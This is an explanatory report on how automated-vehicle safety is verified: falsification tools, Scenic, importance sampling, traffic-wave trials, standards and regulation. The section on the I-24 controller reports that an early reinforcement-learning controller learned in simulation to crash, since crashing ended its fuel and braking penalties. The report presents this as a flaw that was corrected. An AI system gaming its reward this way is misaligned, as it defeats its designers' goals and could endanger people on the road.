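Both comparisons pool many versions of the software. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that constant changes make the totals hard to interpret, since today's car may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that safety researchers routinely pool versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Splitting the data by release would also leave too few crashes in each group.

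Pooling miles across software versions is reasonable for judging whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about next month's software. If an update might introduce a new fault, a strict test would restart the count from zero, requiring another 14 million miles for serious injuries and 272 million for deaths. Passengers and other road users would be exposed to the fault in the meantime. Evidence about a new version therefore has to come mostly from tests before it carries passengers, so Waymo bases release decisions on a separate safety process and uses the crash record to check that process afterward.

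### Searching for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a situation in which a system violates its requirement. It needs only a simulator that can run the software and record what happens, whereas the proofs for cruise control need a mathematical model simple enough to reason about.

The engineer begins by writing the requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about values that change over time. "The gap to the car ahead must always exceed 2 meters" becomes

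always (gap > 2)

The language can also express deadlines. An engineer could require that whenever a pedestrian comes within 30 meters, the car detects the pedestrian within half a second.

A computer then gives each run a robustness, a number saying by how much the run satisfies the requirement. For the gap rule, robustness is the smallest gap during the run minus 2 meters. Suppose three runs differ only in how hard the lead car brakes:

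| Lead car's braking | Smallest gap | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 6 m | 4 | Pass |
| Firm | 2.5 m | 0.5 | Pass |
| Hard | 1.2 m | −0.8 | Failure |

The first two runs would both pass a pass-or-fail test, but robustness shows that the second came much closer to failing, so harder braking is worth trying next.

Simple rules give the value of a more complicated requirement. "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. If two conditions must both hold, the requirement takes the lower of their values, and if either is enough, it takes the higher. A margin of 0.5 meters and a margin of 0.5 seconds are not equally serious, so an engineer has to scale them before combining them, and the choice of scale affects which cases the search tests.

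In the last step, an optimizer chooses the scenarios. It simulates one, changes the speeds, positions or timing slightly, and simulates again. One common method, simulated annealing, keeps changes that lower the robustness but sometimes accepts one that raises it, so that the search does not get stuck near a mild problem when there is a worse one elsewhere. The search ends when robustness falls below zero or the computing limit is reached. Engineers can replay and debug any scenario with negative robustness. If the search finds no such scenario, the system may still be unsafe.

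### Testing vehicles with learned perception

FHWA helped to fund a joint Arizona State and Ohio State project whose research areas included verification and testing in "semi-virtual environments" (Ozguner, 2015, *Collaborative Vehicular Systems*). These environments mix real and simulated parts. The project's full title begins "CPS: Synergy", which confirms that it was a CPS award. It ran from January 2015 to December 2017 at Ohio State (award 1446735) and Arizona State (award 1446730). The public award descriptions give the project's plans but no test results.

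The partner at Arizona State was the Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory, which had developed S-TaLiRo, a widely used falsification tool. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to a simulated car that used a neural network to recognize objects in camera images. The study and the joint project share a laboratory and a subject, but that alone does not show that the award paid for the study.

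A camera makes the search harder because appearance matters. The color of a car or a pedestrian's clothes doesn't affect braking distance, but it may affect whether the network detects the car or pedestrian. An optimizer also can't adjust colors and car models gradually. The researchers therefore used a covering array, a short list of combinations in which every pair of choices appears at least once. Five features with four options each give 1,024 possible combinations, but 16 are enough to cover every pair. The optimizer can then start from these and adjust continuous quantities such as speed and position.

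The team tested the whole loop, from image to braking, rather than the network alone. This matters because many perception errors are harmless. Losing track of a parked car for a tenth of a second may not affect the drive, but the same error just before a pedestrian steps out could cause a crash. A later paper from the group, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, added models of radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also included separate requirements for the sensors and for the whole car, which helps engineers trace a failure to its cause.

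### Describing scenarios with Scenic

An optimizer can only search the scenarios that someone has described. Writing each scenario by hand is slow, but choosing every position at random produces mostly nonsense, such as cars inside buildings. *Scenic: A Language for Scenario Specification and Scene Generation* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a language to address this problem. Researchers at Berkeley developed it in VeHICaL, a CPS Frontier project on vehicles that share control with people.

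A Scenic program describes a set of related scenes using positions, conditions and probabilities. A few lines can specify a badly parked car, half a meter from the curb and angled 10 to 20 degrees from the direction of the road. The software then generates as many different examples as the engineer wants, on any suitable street in the simulator's map.

The researchers first used Scenic to test and improve a neural network that detects cars in images. The network had trouble when one car partly hid another. Replacing a small share of its training images with generated images of overlapping cars improved its precision on such scenes without making it noticeably worse on ordinary ones. This shows that targeted examples can repair a weakness, but not how much they would help with real photographs, because all the images came from a video game.

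VerifAI, a companion tool to Scenic that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues presented in 2019, adds a search for the scenes worth testing. It draws a scenario from a Scenic program, runs it in a simulator, computes the robustness and uses the result to choose the next scenario. It can also analyze the failures for common features and generate new training data from those failures. In one demonstration, a simulated car had to detect traffic cones behind a broken-down vehicle and steer around them, and VerifAI found scenes in which the car violated its safety requirement.

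### Estimating how often crashes happen

Falsification can find a crash, but it doesn't show whether that crash would happen once a week or once a century. Importance sampling estimates how often crashes would happen by simulating rare dangerous events more often than they occur in real driving, then giving each one less weight in the final count.

Suppose that one lane change in 100,000 is a dangerous cut-in, in which another driver moves into the space just ahead of the automated car. An engineer makes one in ten simulated lane changes dangerous, so each dangerous one counts for only 1/10,000 of a normal event. If 1,000 simulated lane changes include 100 dangerous ones, and 5 of those end in a crash, the estimated crash rate is

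(5 × 1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 2 million lane changes

Ordinary simulation would need an average of 2 million lane changes to produce one crash. The estimate is still based on only five crashes, so the engineer would want more runs, which are now practical.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017), mostly at the University of Michigan, applied the method to cut-ins in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*. They modeled human lane changes from data recorded on real roads. In their accelerated tests, 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles of ordinary driving. This speed-up applied to one type of crash and a simple model of an automated car.

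Traffic with many vehicles is harder because danger may build up over a long series of small actions. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), also at Michigan, trained the surrounding simulated vehicles to create that danger. They removed uneventful stretches from the training data so the software learned mainly from moments that affected safety. Evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic. They also tested a real automated car on tracks, where it responded to simulated vehicles as if they were on the road.

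The 2023 work acknowledges a DOT-funded university center and an NSF grant from the agency's civil, mechanical and manufacturing research division, so it is not a CPS result. No CPS grant is known to have funded the lane-change study.

### How well simulation matches the road

The results of all these methods depend on the simulator and on the scenarios that engineers choose. In the cut-in example, if dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the engineer assumed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. In falsification, the optimizer searches for extreme results, so it may find a flaw in the simulator instead of one in the car.

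*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a study by Berkeley, the motoring organization AAA and the electronics company LG, combined simulation with track tests. The researchers built a virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. In simulation, they used Scenic and VerifAI to vary how a pedestrian crossed in front of a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. They then selected simulated failures, near failures and clear passes, and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

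On the track, 62.5 percent of the runs based on simulated failures were also unsafe, and 93.3 percent of those based on simulated passes were safe. Those shares equal 5 in 8 and 14 in 15, so they could come from as few as 23 runs. If the failure group had only eight runs, its true share of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The simulator was useful for deciding what to try on the track. A simulated pass that turns out to be unsafe is a more serious error than a simulated failure that does not recur, because it could put a dangerous car on the road rather than just waste some track time.

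Track tests are too slow to check every simulated failure. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025), Kim and colleagues proposed using recorded driving instead. Their software takes a scenario written in Scenic and finds matching moments in labeled data from real sensors. Engineers can then run the perception software on those recordings and see whether it fails there too. The search was more accurate and far faster than commercial AI models that interpret images. It only works for situations that somebody has already recorded, so it cannot help with the rarest ones. It also cannot show how a recorded road user would have reacted if the automated car had behaved differently.

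Real crashes are another source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into the simulated cars. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is some of the best available evidence about deaths, given how few miles the fleet has driven. But these crashes all came from human mistakes, so they cannot reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

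Waymo's trouble on freeways in 2026 is an example of the second kind. After its cars drove into construction zones, the company paused freeway rides in May, made corrections, and began gradually resuming the rides in late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and six days later the state barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so the problem would not appear in a crash count, and the company's published comparison covers only surface streets. A simulator can test for this fault if its tests require that a car never enter a closed lane and include enough realistic closures. The fault recurred despite any checks Waymo made before resuming service, and the public record does not show which simulations it ran.

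## How did the results reach carmakers, standards and regulators?

The best-documented example of a CPS grant reaching the car industry is a project on traffic jams. Researchers used one automated car to smooth traffic on a small circular track, then tried the idea with 100 cars on a Tennessee interstate, with help from Nissan, Toyota and General Motors. FHWA reports that a testing platform now includes a simulation method from research that FHWA, not NSF, funded. The links to technical standards and safety regulation are much weaker.

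### Traffic waves on a ring track

Dense traffic can stop for no visible reason when one driver slows a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the slowdown grows as it passes back along the road. CPS-VO's *Control of Vehicular Traffic Flow via Low Density Autonomous Vehicles* lists a CPS award to Temple University, from January 2015 to December 2017, to study whether a few automated cars could prevent these stop-and-go waves. Researchers at Rutgers, Arizona and Illinois held matching awards. FHWA does not include the project in its list of seven joint projects.

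For *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane track 260 meters around. One car could control its own speed, though a person always steered it. The other drivers were university employees told to drive as if in rush hour and to close any gap that opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. Stop-and-go waves appeared in all three runs, after one to three minutes.

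The researchers then tried to keep the test car at the average speed of the traffic instead of letting it rush up to the car ahead and brake. The gap in front of it grew when the car ahead sped up and shrank when that car slowed, so less of the wave reached the cars behind. The researchers tested three versions of this control, one per run. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control.

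| Control of the test car | Fuel use, all cars | Hard braking per car per km | Traffic flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a speed chosen by the researchers | −42.5% | 8.58 to 0.12 | +14.1% |
| Trained driver, with a speed chosen by the researchers | −22.1% | 9.50 to 2.27 | +9.8% |
| Software that estimated the average speed itself | −28.1% | 9.66 to 2.47 | −2.5% |

The trained driver's results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the driving style rather than from automation itself. Speed also mattered. In the first run, the wave came back when the researchers raised the test car's speed from 7.5 to 8 meters per second, slightly faster than the traffic around it.

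The fuel savings look large partly because they are measured against a traffic jam. In the third run, the cars used 17.7 liters of fuel per 100 kilometers before the wave formed, 29.0 during the wave and 20.9 with control. The drop in hard braking is the result most relevant to safety, although nobody measured crash risk.

### Cruise control in cars already on sale

Many new cars already have adaptive cruise control, so the next question was whether it calms traffic or makes the waves worse. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues tested seven 2018 cars from two manufacturers in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), with funding from the same four CPS awards. A line of cars is string stable if a small change in speed shrinks as it passes from car to car. The researchers could not see the manufacturers' software, so they recorded how each car followed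 another and fitted a mathematical model to its behavior. All seven systems were string unstable according to the fitted models.

The researchers checked the result for one of the models with seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car. When the lead car slowed by 6 miles per hour, the last car slowed by 25 and its cruise control switched itself off. If every car had amplified the slowdown by the same percentage, each would have increased it by about 23 percent.

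The proof of collision-free cruise control guarantees that no car hits the one ahead, but it doesn't limit how much harder each car brakes than the one in front of it. A line of cars could satisfy the theorem and still require the last driver to take over suddenly during a slowdown.

The *About the Project* page on the Taming Phantom Traffic Jams website concludes that commercial systems need improvement before they can deliver the traffic benefits. It does not report that either manufacturer changed its design in response.

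### The trial in Tennessee

A later CPS grant paid for the move to public roads. Vanderbilt University's *Smoothing Traffic via Energy-efficient Autonomous Driving (STEAD)* describes a plan to start in simulation, then have 100 human drivers follow target speeds from a phone app, and finally put up to 20 automated cars on a freeway. The freeway test came under the grant's transition-to-practice option, which NSF had added to the CPS program in 2014 to help researchers move results toward use. NSF closed the option to new proposals in its 2024 solicitation, though existing projects could still request supplements.

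The freeway test grew well beyond the original plan. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, it ran from November 14 to 18, 2022, on four miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, with about 300 cameras along the road. Four universities ran it as the CIRCLES Consortium, in coordination with Nissan and Tennessee's transportation department. Most of the cars were Nissan Rogues, with some Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. Toyota and General Motors also supported the test. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the consortium's account of the test, has an author from General Motors' research site in Israel. NSF shared the funding with the Departments of Energy and Transportation, so the test is only partly a result of the CPS program.

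*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team developed the controller for the Rogues. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Their first version lost points for using fuel and for accelerating or braking hard. In simulation, it learned to crash, because a crash ended the run and stopped the penalties. A later version also counted the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind it and looked further into the future, and the simulated crashes stopped.

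The early versions set the car's acceleration directly, which the team could do on only a few vehicles. The final version changed just two settings on the Rogue's own cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap. This gave the researchers less control over the car, but it let them equip nearly 100 cars and leave collision avoidance to Nissan's existing system. Their software could also use estimates of traffic speed up to a kilometer ahead, which ordinary cruise control does not have.

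Test drives revealed faults that had not appeared in simulation. The controller was supposed to work only in the westbound lanes, but small GPS errors could make a car stopped in traffic appear to be heading the other way. The team fixed this by comparing the car's last ten positions with a map of the road and taking a majority vote. After drivers complained, the team also kept the speed setting close to the car's recent speed.

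In a simulation based on recorded I-24 traffic, fuel economy rose by 9.1 percent when 4 percent of the cars used the controller. The project aimed for an energy improvement of at least 10 percent on the freeway. Measuring the real effect was harder there than on the ring track, where every car carried a fuel logger. The researchers had to estimate other cars' fuel use from their movements on camera, so the results depend heavily on energy models, as *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains.

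The cameras could measure speeds directly. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, studied one RAV4 with a different controller as it drove through a wave on November 16. The controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop if the car ahead braked as hard as it could, the second was meant to hold a steady target speed, and the third was based on a prediction of what the car ahead would do.

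Speed variance, a measure of how much speeds differ and fluctuate, was 52 percent lower among cars up to 400 meters behind the RAV4 than among cars up to 1,400 meters ahead of it. The effect faded with distance:

| Cars counted behind the RAV4 | Speed variance compared with cars ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

In a lane without an automated car, the same wave passed through the whole stretch. This is good evidence that one car can calm traffic on a short stretch of a real highway, but it comes from one car and one wave. The test also did not isolate the effect of automation, because the cruise control could disengage after a close cut-in, and in slow traffic the driver then followed the controller's commands by hand until the cruise control could engage again.

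In the trial, the RAV4's front sensor also lost track of the car ahead several times, which could make the controller greatly overestimate the gap. The safety proofs cover small measurement errors but not a failure to detect the car ahead.

Carmakers took part in testing CPS-funded research on their own vehicles, which is stronger evidence of industry interest than a citation. It does not show that any of them sells a car with these controllers. Vanderbilt University's *Coordinating Actors via Learning for Lagrangian Systems (CALLS)* (2021) describes another CPS award, under which the research has continued on cars that exchange information to reduce stop-and-go traffic.

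Companies have also worked on the testing tools. Toyota engineers co-authored Arizona State's work on falsification for cars with learned perception, and LG took part in the Berkeley-led track tests that used Scenic. Such joint research gives a company early knowledge of a tool, but doesn't show that the company uses it to decide whether a car is ready for sale.

### FHWA's simulation and truck projects

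Research began to make its way into government tools through the competition that FHWA planned alongside the 2013 joint letter. FHWA's *New Exploratory Advanced Research Request for Proposals* was open until March 15 of that year. Three projects in FHWA's catalog of results closely match topics in the letter: truck platooning at Berkeley, simulation of connected vehicles at Texas A&M, and high-performance vehicle streams at Berkeley and Delft. Projects at Auburn and Michigan studied similar subjects, but the catalog does not list their original topics. FHWA's EAR Program funded all five, so they are not results of NSF grants.

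The Michigan project, which began in 2014 with the University of Minnesota as a partner, developed a form of hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real equipment to a simulated world. A traffic simulator calculated how a connected or automated car would drive, and a real engine in the laboratory ran under the load that driving would create. Instruments measured the engine's fuel use and emissions more precisely than would be practical in a fleet of moving cars.

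FHWA reports that hardware-in-the-loop simulation is now part of CARMA, its platform for research on cooperative driving, in which automated vehicles share information with each other and with road infrastructure. Universities and private companies also use CARMA. FHWA's statement is direct evidence that the platform uses the general method, but it does not show how much of the Michigan system remains.

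The Texas A&M project, with Battelle and Siemens, linked a traffic simulator to a radio network simulator. The combined simulator could also take in live data from real vehicles and traffic signals. Engineers could use it to see what happens to traffic when the radio link fails, a test that would be hard to repeat safely on a public road.

The truck projects began in 2013 and tested cooperative adaptive cruise control, which is adaptive cruise control with radio communication between vehicles, so a following truck can start to brake as soon as the lead truck does. Auburn University worked with the truck maker Peterbilt, the parts supplier Meritor, the platooning company Peloton Technology and a trucking research institute. On a track in Ohio, their two-truck platoon used up to 7 percent less fuel overall, with peak savings of 5 percent for the lead truck and 10 percent for the following truck.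 The team estimated that 60 percent of trucks would need the technology before it improved traffic flow on particular routes.

Berkeley's team, which included Volvo's technology arm, ran three trucks in ordinary traffic on California highways. When a car moved in between two trucks, the system split the platoon, made the truck behind the car a new leader and adjusted the following gap. This matters for safety because other drivers will sometimes cut into a platoon. FHWA's catalog gives no crash or near-miss rates from these drives.

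A separate FHWA study by the contractor Leidos found that cooperative cruise control reduced drivers' workload and could improve safety if a clear alarm sounded whenever the driver had to step in. However, while they were learning, drivers who had to merge into the short gaps between vehicles collided more often than the researchers thought acceptable. Leidos recommended adding automated help with merging.

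FHWA's program does not pay for commercialization, so other funders had to take the truck research further. In documents dated 2019 to 2022, the U.S. Department of Transportation set out plans and performance measures for an independent evaluation of early truck platooning. The documents show that government interest lasted beyond the first trials, but they do not establish that the trials led to the evaluation.

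### Technical standards

Three standards deal with problems that CPS researchers have also studied. The closest match is IEEE 2846, published in 2022, which covers the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving should make about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Its drafters drew on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. In the notation of the cruise control proof, Mobileye's minimum following distance is

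ε*v* + *A*ε²/2 + (*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

Multiplying out the squared term gives the same formula that Loos and colleagues proved safe in 2011. For the earlier example of a car at 25 meters per second behind one at 20, both versions give 33.8 meters. Anyone who assumes a reaction time, a worst-case acceleration and two braking limits will arrive at the same distance, so the match is not evidence that one group borrowed from the other. It is also uncertain whether the CPS program funded the 2011 proof.

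UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. Its main author was Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, so academic research clearly influenced it, but that is not enough to credit a particular grant program.

The third standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL from the industry association ASAM, is a language for describing driving scenarios. It has much the same purpose as Scenic, which shows that industry and university researchers saw the same need, but not that ASAM adopted Scenic's design. The testing company Foretellix contributed an earlier language of its own to the ASAM effort.

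### Regulators

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA writes the standards, checks some vehicles after they go on sale, investigates possible defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve models before sale. A company can therefore use a proof or a falsification tool to develop its software without showing the results to the government.

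The program's partner is FHWA rather than NHTSA, so CPS grants have no built-in path to the officials who write vehicle standards. Researchers can still reach policymakers in other ways. Taming Phantom Traffic Jams' *Outreach* records that the traffic-wave team presented its findings at the 2018 Washington Auto Show, to an audience that included policymakers attending a Senate field hearing. The presentation is not evidence that the research changed a rule or a bill.

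NHTSA has considered asking for more evidence in advance. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases. Proofs and simulated tests could be useful in these reviews, since a company has to explain in its safety case why its evidence is sufficient. Later in 2025, the Department of Transportation announced plans to update standards written for vehicles with human drivers, including rules on gear shifts and windshield wipers. Those changes concern equipment and would not test how well the software drives.

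So far, regulators have acted mainly on what automated cars do on public roads. California requires companies to hold permits for driverless cars and can restrict or suspend those permits. Sataua reported that the state barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 after the construction-closure incident, in which Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The state imposed the restriction despite Waymo's favorable crash record because the cars had failed at a task that any freeway driver has to perform.

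Recalls can follow the same pattern. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Federal investigators had already opened an inquiry. The rule the cars broke is simple enough to write as a formal requirement and test in simulation, but the regulator stepped in because of how the cars behaved on real streets.
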